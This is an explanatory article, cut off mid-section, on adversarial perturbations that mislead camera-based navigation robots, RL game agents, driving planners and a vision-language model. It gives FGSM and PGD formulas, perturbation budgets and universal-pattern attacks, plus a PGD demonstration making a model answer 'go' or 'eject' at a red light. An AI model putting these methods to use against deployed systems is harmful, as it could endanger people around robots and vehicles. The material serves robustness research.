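# Adversarial perturbations against embodied navigation agents

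## What does a navigation agent do, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

An embodied navigation agent is a real or simulated robot that uses a neural network to choose its movements from camera images. It usually works indoors, on tasks such as reaching a point in an unfamiliar flat, finding a chair, or following a direction like "go past the sofa and wait by the door". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to make a neural network's output wrong, and the vulnerability of image-processing networks to such changes is well documented. In an image classifier the resulting error is a wrong label, while a navigation agent makes a wrong turn and has to continue from the wrong place.

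Most research on these agents happens in simulators. Training a robot in a real building is slow, the robot can hurt people or break things while it learns, and nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

### One episode, step by step

*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used simulator and described a typical episode, meaning one attempt to reach one goal. The simulated robot is an upright cylinder, 0.2 m across and 1.5 m tall, placed in a scanned building. It has a forward-facing colour camera with 256 × 256 pixels, plus an idealised GPS and compass that give its position and the direction of the goal. Some versions add a depth sensor, which measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows. The goal is a point on the same floor, at a walking distance of between 1 m and 30 m.

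At each step the agent receives an observation made up of the camera image, the depth image if there is one, and the position readings. The policy, the agent's learned function, turns this observation into a probability for each of four movement commands: forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, or stop. The agent issues one of them, and the simulator then moves the cylinder and renders the view from its new position. The episode succeeds only if the agent issues the stop command within 0.2 m of the goal, and it fails if the agent has not done so after 500 commands.

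These steps are small. Crossing a 5 m room takes 20 forward commands and a right-angle turn takes nine, so one wrong command puts the agent only slightly off course, and it can often correct the mistake a moment later. But each command also determines what the camera shows next, so after a wrong turn the agent chooses its next command from a different view.

### The same loop in symbols

Researchers write this loop as a Markov decision process. In the notation of Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Attack*, it has five parts: the set of possible states S, the set of commands A, the transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after command a in state s, the reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and command, whatever happened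 before. The policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each command, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In the Habitat experiment, the agent's reward for each step is the number of metres it moved closer to the goal, minus 0.01 for the time spent, plus 10 if it reaches the goal. The reward is therefore 0.24 for a forward command straight towards the goal and -0.01 for a turn on the spot.

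A camera image shows only part of the state, since two corridors can look alike. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the partially observable version of the process, in which the agent gets an observation oₜ that depends on the hidden state. The policy π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, I) depends on all observations so far and on the instruction I, if there is one. Ying and colleagues keep the simpler form and treat the observation as the state.

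### Three tasks, and the buildings they take place in

The episode above is an example of PointGoal, the task of reaching given coordinates. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, distinguished it from ObjectGoal, in which the agent is given only a category, such as "refrigerator", and has to find one. For ObjectGoal, the agent needs some knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep them, and success needs a more careful definition. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, recommended counting an episode as a success only if the agent issues the stop command at a spot it can physically occupy, within about 1 m of the object's surface, from which the object can be seen. *Stubborn* (2022) uses a typical setup, which follows the yearly Habitat Challenge. The agent receives colour and depth images along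 with GPS and compass readings, and it has the same four commands and a limit of 500 steps.

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent follows a route instruction in ordinary language. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard dataset, Room-to-Room, which has 21,567 instructions, averaging 29 words, for 7,189 paths. One instruction tells the agent to go upstairs, pass a piano and wait by some moose antlers.

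Most of the scenery comes from two collections of scanned buildings, Gibson and Matterport3D, and Habitat can load either. Gibson has 572 spaces, of which Savva and colleagues kept the 106 with the cleanest reconstructions. Matterport3D has 90 buildings, generally larger, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. Room-to-Room also uses the Matterport3D buildings, but it originally ran in a separate program, the Matterport3D Simulator, where the agent can stand only at fixed viewpoints. These viewpoints are 2.25 m apart on average and form a graph. Each command moves the agent directly to a neighbouring viewpoint. The average building has 117 viewpoints, with about four neighbours each.

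This difference matters when comparing attacks. A Room-to-Room path has four to six links, so one wrong choice accounts for a large part of the journey and can put the agent in another room. In Habitat, one wrong choice moves the agent a quarter of a metre. Later researchers transferred the Room-to-Room paths to Habitat, so readers cannot tell from the dataset's name which kind of movement a study used.

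On the Room-to-Room test set, without any attack, the first neural network succeeded in 20.4% of cases, compared with 86.4% for people. According to Wang and colleagues, the best systems now exceed 85% in simulated buildings they have not seen before. In the same survey's tests on a physical robot in ten real scenes, a representative method with only a colour camera succeeded 22% of the time, down from 61% in simulation. An attack result from a simulator is, by itself, weak evidence of how an attack would affect a robot that already fails most of the time without one.

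### Four ways to build the agent

An end-to-end agent uses one trained network to turn the image into a command. In the version that Savva and colleagues tested, a small convolutional network condenses the image into a list of numbers. A recurrent unit, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, combines these numbers with the direction of the goal and outputs a probability for each command. The network learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) over 75 million steps. On the Gibson test buildings, the agent with only a depth sensor succeeded in 89% of episodes, the one with only a colour camera in 64%, and one with no camera, just GPS and compass, in 62%.

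The blind agent's score is a useful baseline for judging attacks. If a perturbation makes a colour-camera agent score far below it, the images are probably misleading the agent rather than just giving it no useful information. This isn't proof, because a network that learned to rely on a camera may also cope badly with meaningless noise.

A modular agent divides navigation among separate components. Savva and colleagues compared their networks with a classic robotics pipeline of this kind, whose components estimate the robot's position, build a map and plan a path on it. With colour and depth images, the pipeline succeeded in 62% of Gibson episodes. For ObjectGoal, a modular agent also needs an object detector, which marks on the map where it has found, say, a chair. The planner then computes a route to the mark. Because the planner never receives pixels directly, an attacker has to work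 through the detector or the map, by hiding the real chair or creating a false one.

At each step, VLN agents on the viewpoint graph mostly choose which neighbouring viewpoint to move to. *History Aware Multimodal Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Chen, Guhur and colleagues, 2021) presents HAMT, a common target of attacks. HAMT is a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of its input to every other part. Its input is the instruction, the current panorama cut into separate views, and all earlier panoramas and turns. The network computes a score for each view that leads to a neighbouring viewpoint, and one for stopping. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because past panoramas stay in the input, an altered image can still influence choices several steps later.

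The newest of the four designs uses a general-purpose vision-language model, not trained for navigation, to choose each move. *MapGPT* (2024) prompts the model (GPT-4V, in one version) with the instruction, the moves so far, a picture towards each reachable viewpoint, and a text map listing which places connect. Each option has a letter, and A is always "stop". The model returns its reasoning, a plan for several steps ahead, and one letter. The next prompt includes the plan, so a misreading at one viewpoint can persist as text after the misleading picture is gone.

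### How researchers keep score

Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes that end close enough to the goal. The threshold is 0.2 m in the Habitat experiment, 0.36 m in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022), 1 m in most ObjectGoal work and 3 m in Room-to-Room. The agent must issue the stop command itself. Just passing through the right spot does not count, because Anderson and colleagues wanted evidence that the agent had recognised the goal.

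SPL, success weighted by path length, gives less credit for detours. For N episodes,

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Here is an invented example with four episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 m.

| Episode | Without attack | Credit | Under attack | Credit |
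|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success after 10 m | 1.0 | success after 20 m | 0.5 |
| 2 | success after 12.5 m | 0.8 | failure | 0 |
| 3 | success after 20 m | 0.5 | success after 25 m | 0.4 |
| 4 | failure | 0 | failure | 0 |

SR falls from 75% to 50%. SPL falls much more steeply, from 2.3/4 = 0.575 to 0.9/4 = 0.225, because the journeys that still succeed are longer.

*AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) calculates attack success rate (ASR) only over episodes that the agent completes with clean images. ASR is the share of these that the agent fails when the images are altered. In the example, the agent completes three episodes with clean images and fails one of them with altered images, so the ASR is 33%. Other studies calculate ASR as the share of individual images for which the attack changes the agent's command. The two measures can differ because an attack may change many commands but cause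 few failed episodes if the agent keeps recovering.

Navigation error (NE) is the distance in metres between the agent's stopping point and the goal. For Room-to-Room, Anderson and colleagues measured this distance along the shortest path in the graph, while Wang and colleagues, and Li and Jiang, define it as the straight-line distance. An agent on the wrong side of a wall can be half a metre from its goal in a straight line but a long walk away.

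Batra and colleagues point out that an agent that travels 30 m and stops just outside the limit gets an SPL of zero, the same as one that never moves, and that turning on the spot does not lower SPL. An attack that makes the agent spin for a while and then lets it continue would therefore not affect SPL. *StopWatch* (2026) raises a further objection for ObjectGoal, which is that the shortest path presumes the agent already knows where the object is, when in fact it has to search. Low scores are therefore normal in ObjectGoal, and the fair comparison is between the same agent on the same episodes with and without the attack.

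### The perturbation and its budget

Li and Jiang write the attack on a camera image as

õₜ = clip(oₜ + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker adds a pattern δ to the observation, and the clip operation keeps every value within the range an image can have. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget, which means that no value in the pattern may exceed ε in magnitude. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, usually between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, each may move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Each change is small, but the attacker can choose the direction of all of them, for instance with gradient methods, which calculate how the network's output responds to each value. Other budgets limit the total size of the change. An adversarial patch allows strong changes inside one small area and none outside it.

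An adversarial perturbation changes only the agent's input. In Ying and colleagues' version of the decision process, the agent draws its command from π(a | s + δ), but the next state and the reward depend on the true state s. A table therefore remains in place even if the altered image makes the network respond as if the floor were open.

### Where attacks differ

Some attackers change the live camera image, which requires access to the video stream or something on the lens. Ying and colleagues suggest that a sticker on the sensor could work. Some agents compare what they see with stored pictures, such as photographs saved at points along a known route, and an attacker can alter one of these instead of the live image. The change then affects every later journey that relies on that picture. An attacker can also alter the surroundings without touching the robot's hardware or software, using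 a printed patch, a recoloured object or, as in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025), the room lighting. Such a change has to keep working as the robot approaches and the viewing angle shifts.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses only inputs and outputs, which can be detailed. The attacker in *AdvNav* records the probability of every available command and the final navigation scores, and uses both to improve the pattern. This attacker knows more than the term "black-box" suggests, since someone watching a delivery robot from across a lobby would see only where it goes.

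An attacker who recomputes the pattern for each frame can fit it to exactly what the camera shows, but must run a computation inside the robot's control loop at every step. Ying and colleagues consider this impractical and instead study universal perturbations, which apply one fixed pattern, computed beforehand, to every observation. *AdvNav* also applies a single pattern to all frames.

Finally, the attacker may want any failure or a particular outcome. Ying and colleagues minimise the agent's expected reward, so it can fail in any way. A targeted attack aims at a specific command or destination. The two kinds of attack need different evidence, because agents often fail without being attacked but seldom reach an attacker's chosen destination by chance.

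### Neighbouring problems

Dust, motion blur and a dim lamp can all send an agent the wrong way, but they are not adversarial perturbations because nobody computed them to mislead it. The difference can be hard to see in the image. The patterns in *AdvNav* imitate fog or dirt on the lens, but a search procedure selects the ones that disrupt navigation most. A good study therefore also tests random changes of the same strength. Without that comparison, a drop in SR might only show that the agent performs badly on poor images.

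The meaning of the words on a misleading sign, such as a printed "turn left", can fool an agent whose model can read. An adversarial perturbation doesn't need to mean anything to people.

Backdoors are planted earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data or process so that the finished agent behaves normally until a trigger, such as a certain object, comes into view, and then does what the attacker planned. An adversarial perturbation requires no access to training. The attacker looks for inputs that the trained network gets wrong, even if the developers trained it on clean data.

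## How can a small change in pixels flip one movement command?

If an agent always takes the most probable movement command, only the order of the network's scores matters. It goes forward whether "forward" and "left" score 2.1 and 1.5 or 1.81 and 1.80. To flip the command, an attacker only has to change the scores enough for the second-best command to overtake the best.

### The decision margin

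This gap is the decision margin. For an image x it is

g(x) = z_forward(x) − z_left(x)

where z is the score of each command. The command flips when a perturbation lowers g by more than its present value. If these are the only two commands with a real chance, the softmax function gives "forward" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), so a margin of 0.6 corresponds to 0.65 and a margin of zero to 0.5.

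Some agents choose each command at random according to its probability. These agents have no sharp threshold, and a smaller margin only makes the wrong command more frequent.

Margins also change along a route. "Forward" probably leads by a lot in the middle of a corridor and by very little at a junction where two directions are about equally good. A perturbation budget too small to flip the command in the corridor can therefore be enough at the junction.

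### The linear case

The arithmetic is easiest if the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values, g(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b. Each weight wᵢ is the amount by which the margin rises when that pixel value rises by one unit. Adding a pattern δ changes the margin by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. If no value may move by more than ε, the most damaging pattern moves every value by the full ε, against the sign of its weight:

δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ), which lowers the margin by ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

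*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this sum to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the largest shift is ε · m · n. The budget ε limits each value separately, so the largest shift grows with the number of values even when ε stays the same.

This example uses invented weights, each either 0.0005 or −0.0005. The input is a 256 × 256 colour image, whose 196,608 values are scaled from 0 to 1. ε is 2/255, or two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. "Forward" leads "left" by 0.6.

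| Change to the image | Shift in the margin | New margin | Probability of "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Every value moved against its weight | −0.77 | −0.17 | 0.46 |
| Every value moved in a random direction | about ±0.002 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The change to each pixel value shifts the margin by only about 0.000004. In the aligned pattern, all 196,608 shifts have the same sign and add up to 0.77. With random signs, about half of the shifts raise the margin and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. Their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values, so the aligned pattern shifts the margin about 443 times as far. To shift the margin by 0.6, random noise would have to change each pixel value by more than twice its full range, which is impossible.

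Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. If a few pixels carry most of the weight, the aligned pattern has a smaller advantage over noise. Clipping also weakens the attack slightly, because a black pixel can't get any darker. A smaller 84 × 84 greyscale image with the same weights would allow a shift of only 0.03, although a network trained on such small images would probably have larger weights.

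### Two ways to find the pattern

A real network has no single list of weights. It does have a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel value on the output, and the standard training algorithm, backpropagation, computes the whole gradient in one pass. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the gradient as if it were the list of weights:

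x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the network's parameters and J is a loss that is low when the network assigns high probability to the answer y. To attack a policy, the attacker sets y to the agent's most probable command. Raising the loss then makes that command less probable. An attacker who wants "left" can instead use the gradient of the margin between "left" and that command.

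For a truly linear model, FGSM finds the worst possible pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with logistic regression, a linear classifier they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That budget is very large for a photograph, but these digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single jump with many small steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

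xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size. The projection Π takes any pixel value that has moved further than ε from the original and puts it back at the limit. FGSM is a single PGD step of size ε.

PGD can find different patterns from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it on five small images of digits and objects, using 100,000 random starting points for each, and the final losses for each image were close together, without extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better, but note that a much worse pattern could still exist where PGD doesn't reach. If PGD fails to flip a command, that is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the command is stable.

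### The first demonstration on learned policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) describe *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* as the first study to use adversarial examples against a trained reinforcement-learning agent while it acts. The agents played the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The researchers trained them with three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C) and attacked up to three of the best policies for each combination of game and algorithm. Each policy's input was the last four screens, in 84 × 84 greyscale with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attacker had full access to the network and applied FGSM. Each reported result is an average score over ten runs.

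With ε = 0.001, the score fell by half or more in many cases across all three algorithms, though agents trained with DQN were the most vulnerable. Attacks computed on a separately trained policy also worked, but less well.

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. When Huang and colleagues converted the altered screens to ordinary 8-bit images, the images were identical to the originals. The networks are sensitive enough to react to changes this small, but an attacker would have to insert the altered values directly into the network's input, because saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase the changes.

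The researchers also tried a budget that limits the total change instead of the change per value. For an input of 28,224 values and ε = 0.001, the total can be about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. This version did the most damage. In one Pong example, it added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

A game score is an indirect measure of flipped commands, since it also depends on when the flips happen and whether the agent recovers. A drop could also mean that the agents cope badly with any disturbance. Kos and Song (2017) tested that possibility in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, using an agent trained to play Pong from 42 × 42 greyscale images. Random noise of strength up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent, while noise of 0.05 severely reduced its score. FGSM succeeded at much lower strengths (they tested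 0.001 and 0.005). The comparison isn't exact, because their noise only brightened pixels while FGSM also darkens them, but the result fits the linear arithmetic, which predicts that FGSM needs smaller changes than random noise.

Later researchers formalized the problem and strengthened the attacks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) points out that the usual model of partial observation doesn't cover an attacker. That model gives each observation a fixed probability, as with sensor noise, whereas an attacker picks the worst observation available. The paper therefore defines a new version of the decision process. It also introduces an attack that searches for the perturbation that changes the agent's action most. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the attacker as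 well. The trained attacker did significantly more damage than many existing attacks, so the perturbation that changes a single action most is not always the one that harms the agent most. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Pan, Xiao and colleagues moved from simulation to a physical test, using a printed patch to attack a small robot.

### Where real networks depart from the linear case

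Many image networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into a huge number of regions and the network is linear inside each one. Each region has its own weights, so the arithmetic above holds exactly only until the altered image crosses into another region.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a way to find every linear piece along the straight line between two images, and applies it to the line from a test image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas the strict form of the linear explanation predicts that both images lie on one piece. The pieces might still have had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was over 250%, so the gradient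 that FGSM uses describes the network poorly by the end of the step.

FGSM nevertheless fooled those networks. These measurements rule out the literal account of linearity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, but a looser one may still hold. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) explains that approximate linearity would explain both why adversarial examples are common and why simple algorithms find them. A competing explanation is that in a space with very many dimensions, most points lie close to the boundary of any region that takes up a fair share of the space. That explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why one gradient is enough to find them.

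Multiplying ε by the sum of the absolute gradient values only estimates the shift. The real shift can be smaller or larger, so an attacker has to run the altered image through the network to measure it. PGD usually does better than FGSM because it corrects its direction as the gradient changes. Mądry and colleagues also found that the larger a perturbation was, the less it resembled the gradient at the original image.

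The boundary between two commands can also be irregular. Kos and Song altered a single Pong frame along two directions, one given by FGSM and the other random, and mapped the agent's command at each point. The commands changed over short distances on the map. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since this agent draws its commands at random and each point shows the most common of only seven draws.

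### When the output is a speed, an angle or a waypoint

Some robots and most driving networks output numbers, such as a speed or a steering angle. In the linear case, a perturbation shifts the angle by up to ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|, and even a tiny one has some effect. An agent that takes the top-scoring command from a discrete set is unaffected until the shift exceeds that command's margin over the second-best, and then the whole movement changes.

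Pan and colleagues attack discrete commands with the same type of loss that trains classifiers, and continuous ones with the squared distance between the agent's output and a bad target action. The choice of loss determines whether the attacker controls the direction of the error. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) compares several losses on a simulated car. Maximising the sum of the steering angles makes the car veer right, and minimising it makes the car veer left. Maximising the absolute difference from normal steering produces a large error, which may be to the left or the right.

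An attack on a steering model counts as successful only if it shifts the output past a threshold, so reported success rates depend on where researchers set it. In an example from *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), a small perturbation changes the predicted angle from −4.25° to −2.25°. The change is nearly half the original angle, but only two degrees. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) sets the threshold at a deviation of 0.3 in the model's steering output. In one of its examples, a variant of FGSM causes a deviation of only 0.07, while other attacks come close to 0.3 or exceed it.

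Much larger errors are possible. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) shows an image for which a perturbation with ε = 2 changes the steering angle from 0.1° to 21°. Averaged over driving videos, the attack caused steering errors of 29.2° and 25.6° in two networks but only 3.5° in a third. The tests used recorded images, so the wrong angles never changed the car's position.

Waypoints, the points on a planned path, can also be continuous outputs. But some networks that appear to generate a path freely actually choose one from a fixed list, so the decision margin matters again. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studied four such planners for self-driving cars. One scores 4,096 ready-made paths and returns the highest-scoring one. This choice jumps abruptly between paths and has no useful gradient, so the attacker replaces it, only when calculating the attack, with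 an average of all the paths weighted by their softmax probabilities.

All the attacks in the main comparison had the same budget, ε = 8/255 on the front camera. On the planner DiffusionDrive, an attack that changed the network's internal image features as much as possible didn't reduce the driving score. PGD on the planner's training loss reduced it by 16%. An attack that pushed the chosen path towards collisions, the road edge and sudden braking reduced it by 60%, and the share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 1% to 38%. How much an attack disturbs the network's features therefore matters less than whether it pushes the planner towards a harmful path.

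Bouzidi and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget ε against another of the planners, which collided in about 10% of scenes without an attack. The collision rate was 30% at ε = 2/255, 51% at 8/255, and 54% at both 16/255 and 32/255. At ε = 8/255, going from 5 to 50 PGD steps raised it from 32% to 61%. In the linear case the shift would keep growing in proportion to ε, so the levelling-off is another sign that the simple arithmetic has limits, although collision rate is a coarse measure of the shift. The rates come from planned paths in recorded scenes rather than from actual driving.

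### When the policy has memory

In a recurrent agent, the margin g(oₜ, hₜ₋₁) depends on both the new observation oₜ and hₜ₋₁, the network's summary of everything before it. An attacker who starts at step t can change only oₜ, and if the earlier images strongly favoured "forward", the summary may keep the margin wide enough to withstand the change. An attacker who also altered the earlier images has already corrupted the summary, so the margin may have shrunk or disappeared before the new image arrives.

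The Atari agents take the last four screens as input, so the newest screen makes up a quarter of the values. In the linear case with equal weights, altering only that screen produces a quarter of the possible shift. After altering four screens in a row, the attacker controls the whole input.

Memory can therefore help the attacker or the defender. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports that a policy with recurrent memory can be more robust to altered observations, though its agents weren't navigating buildings from camera images. Recurrent networks offer no special protection against gradient methods. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train.

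When Kos and Song altered only every tenth frame in Pong, at ε = 0.001, the attack was not very effective. When they also added each pattern to the next nine frames, the attack worked as well as computing a new pattern for every frame. A pattern fitted to one image evidently still works on the similar images that soon follow. Universal perturbations extend this reuse by applying one pattern to many different images.

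### Stop or go at a red light

The same calculation works on general-purpose vision-language models, because they also select their output by score. At each point in its answer, the model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, outputs the one with the highest score. In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrated this with PaliGemma 2, an openly available model with about three billion parameters. The image showed a red traffic light, and the fixed text prompt was "should I stop or go?" The model answered "stop" when given the unaltered image.

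The attacker in this demonstration has the full model and knows the prompt, but can change only the image. The loss is the margin, the score of "stop" minus the score of "go", and PGD lowers it over 20 steps. NVIDIA published the scores from during the attack. The last column is calculated from only these two words' scores.

| PGD step | Score of "stop" | Score of "go" | Margin of "stop" | Probability of "stop" |
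|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | −4.2 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | −8.1 | 0.0003 |

The answer flipped between steps 4 and 8. Most of the change came from a drop in the score for "stop", while the score for "go" rose by less than two points. By step 20 the wrong answer was far ahead, so a slightly different image might well have produced it too.

NVIDIA then used the same method to make the model answer "eject", a word that the designer of a driving system probably would not have planned for. An agent with four movement commands can only choose the wrong one of those four, but a program that passes on a language model's answer without checking it has to handle any word in the vocabulary.

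This demonstration used one image and one prompt, with no vehicle attached, so it doesn't give a success rate. The attacker's task was also easy because the first word of the answer was the whole decision. MapGPT gives the letter of its chosen move only after writing out its reasoning and plan. To attack an agent like that, an attacker would have to find a pattern that still changes the letter after all that text, some of which could describe the scene correctly and favour the right move.

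## How do flipped commands add up to a wrong route?

One flipped command ruins a journey only if the agent fails to undo it. The agent's ability to undo the error depends on how far a single command moves it, what it knows about the goal's position, and whether the next image also misleads it.

### Six choices in a row

Suppose an agent on a viewpoint graph has to make six choices to reach its goal, and an attack gives it a 10% chance of getting each one wrong. If it never recovers from an error, it reaches the goal in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of episodes. If it recovers from half of its errors, the chance of an unrecovered error at each choice falls to 5%, and it reaches the goal in 0.95⁶, or 74%, of episodes.

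| Chance of a wrong choice | On route, no recovery | On route, half of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 86% |
| 10% | 53% | 74% |
| 30% | 12% | 38% |

This arithmetic wrongly treats the six choices as independent. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that in a sequential task later observations depend on earlier actions, which violates a common assumption of statistical learning. An agent that learned from demonstrations of correct routes has seen few images from anywhere else. After one wrong choice, it makes the next from an unfamiliar view, so a second error becomes more likely.

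In Habitat, an agent can recover from most wrong commands. A straight 10 m journey takes 40 forward commands of the 500 allowed, which leaves 460 for mistakes, and a wrong turn uses only two (the turn and its reversal). But a wrong "stop" ends the episode immediately. If an attack gave each of those 40 forward commands a 1% chance of becoming "stop", about a third of the episodes would end early.

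### Random errors and steady ones

A PointGoal agent with GPS and compass can easily correct a wrong turn. After an unwanted left turn, the readings show that the goal now lies 10° further to the right. If the next image is unaltered, the agent will probably turn back.

*Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* tested an agent under frequent but random errors. The simulated robot moved imprecisely and its depth images were noisy, but it always had its exact position and heading. It succeeded in 99.8% of episodes in Gibson buildings. The errors lengthened its paths, giving an SPL of 80%, but even a planner with the full map reached only 84% under the same conditions. The position readings were essential, since the strongest earlier result without them on the realistic version of the task was 71.7%.

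Random errors also partly cancel. If an agent made 25 uncorrected errors of 10° each, to the left or right at random, its heading would typically end up about 50° off. If all 25 went to the left, it would be 250° off. A fixed pattern on every image can produce such one-sided errors. If the pattern shifts the decision margin towards "left" in most views, it causes wrong left turns and also interferes with the right turns that would correct them. A pattern that pushes different ways in different views can do damage too, for example by making the agent turn left at one view and right at the next until its 500 commands run out.

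### Recovery without an attacker

Agents that follow route instructions have no sensor reading that points to the goal, and they recover much less often than agents that have one. *MOON* (2026) measures recovery for four recent VLN policies, using Room-to-Room instructions in Habitat with no attacker. It counts an agent as off route once it is more than 2 m from the correct path. The agents went on to succeed from 13.7% of the 915 points where they had just gone off route, compared with 76.0% of 1,465 points about halfway through episodes in which they never left the route.

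The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the episodes with deviations probably include harder instructions and buildings. Smaller errors are also less serious, since brief excursions that return to the route occur mostly in successful episodes. But the 50% recovery rate in the example above looks too high for errors of this size. With a recovery rate of 13.7%, the share of episodes on route after six choices would be 58%, barely higher than with no recovery.

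The agent could still succeed from most of these positions. At 320 points where it had failed, the researchers deleted its memory of earlier images and let it try eight times, with some randomness in its choice of commands. At least one attempt succeeded at 61.6% of the points, compared with 30.3% when the agent kept its memory. In the main test, which allowed one attempt per point, deleting the memory raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6%. At points on the route, deleting it lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%.

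*MOON* attributes the failures to "behavioral inertia", a tendency to keep going straight. When an agent had just left the route with a forward step, a shortest-path planner would have continued without turning in 1.9% of cases. The agents kept going straight in 48.1% of cases with their memory and 10.9% without it.

Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a second explanation in *Verify then Steer*. They studied 100 failed runs of NaVIDA, one of the same four policies, and used the network's attention, the weight it puts on each part of its input, to estimate which part of the instruction it was following. When attention had reached the end of the instruction, successful runs had on average covered 80% of the distance to the goal, and failed runs only 18%. The researchers then replaced recent off-route images in the agent's memory with plain grey ones, and the estimate moved back to an earlier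 part of the instruction in over 91% of cases. They conclude that the agent takes views of the wrong rooms as proof of progress. In their example, an agent told to wait outside the house stops while still indoors.

If misread views were the main problem, deleting only those views should restore most of the lost success. *MOON* reports this test at 779 points ten or more steps after the deviation. Deleting the off-route images raised success from 13.1% to 16.3%, while deleting everything raised it to 26.3%. Shuffling the memory, or swapping in images from another building, barely changed the result. Misread views therefore seem to be a small part of the problem, at least across these four policies. The grey-image test shows that they affect the network's attention, but it doesn't show that they cause the failure.

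An attack may not need to last if the agent has trouble getting back to its route. *CorrectNav* (2025) notes that even without an attack, a few imperfect steps can add up to a large deviation, from which earlier models struggled to return. If an attacker pushed an agent 2 m off its route and then stopped, the agent might seldom come back, but none of these studies tested this with a perturbation.

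### One pattern for the whole journey

Ying and colleagues developed a theory for the opposite case, in which the same pattern covers every image from start to finish. Their δ-disturbed Markov decision process is the ordinary process with a sixth element, the pattern δ. (State-adversarial decision processes, an earlier model, let the attacker choose a different perturbation in each state.) An agent that sees everything through the pattern behaves exactly like an agent with clean images and a different policy:

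π_δ(a | s) = π(a | s + δ)

So the standard theory of reinforcement learning still applies, with the aim reversed. A developer changes the network's weights to raise the expected total reward J, while the attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for the pattern within the budget that minimizes J.

To improve a pattern step by step, the attacker needs to know how a small change in δ affects J. The disturbed policy gradient theorem gives the answer:

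∇_δ J_δ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Q_δ(s, a) · ∇_δ log π(a | s + δ) ]

The expectation E is an average over states s and commands a, and each factor has a plain meaning:

- The states in the average come from journeys with the pattern switched on, and later states count for less. They may include rooms that the agent would never enter without the attack.
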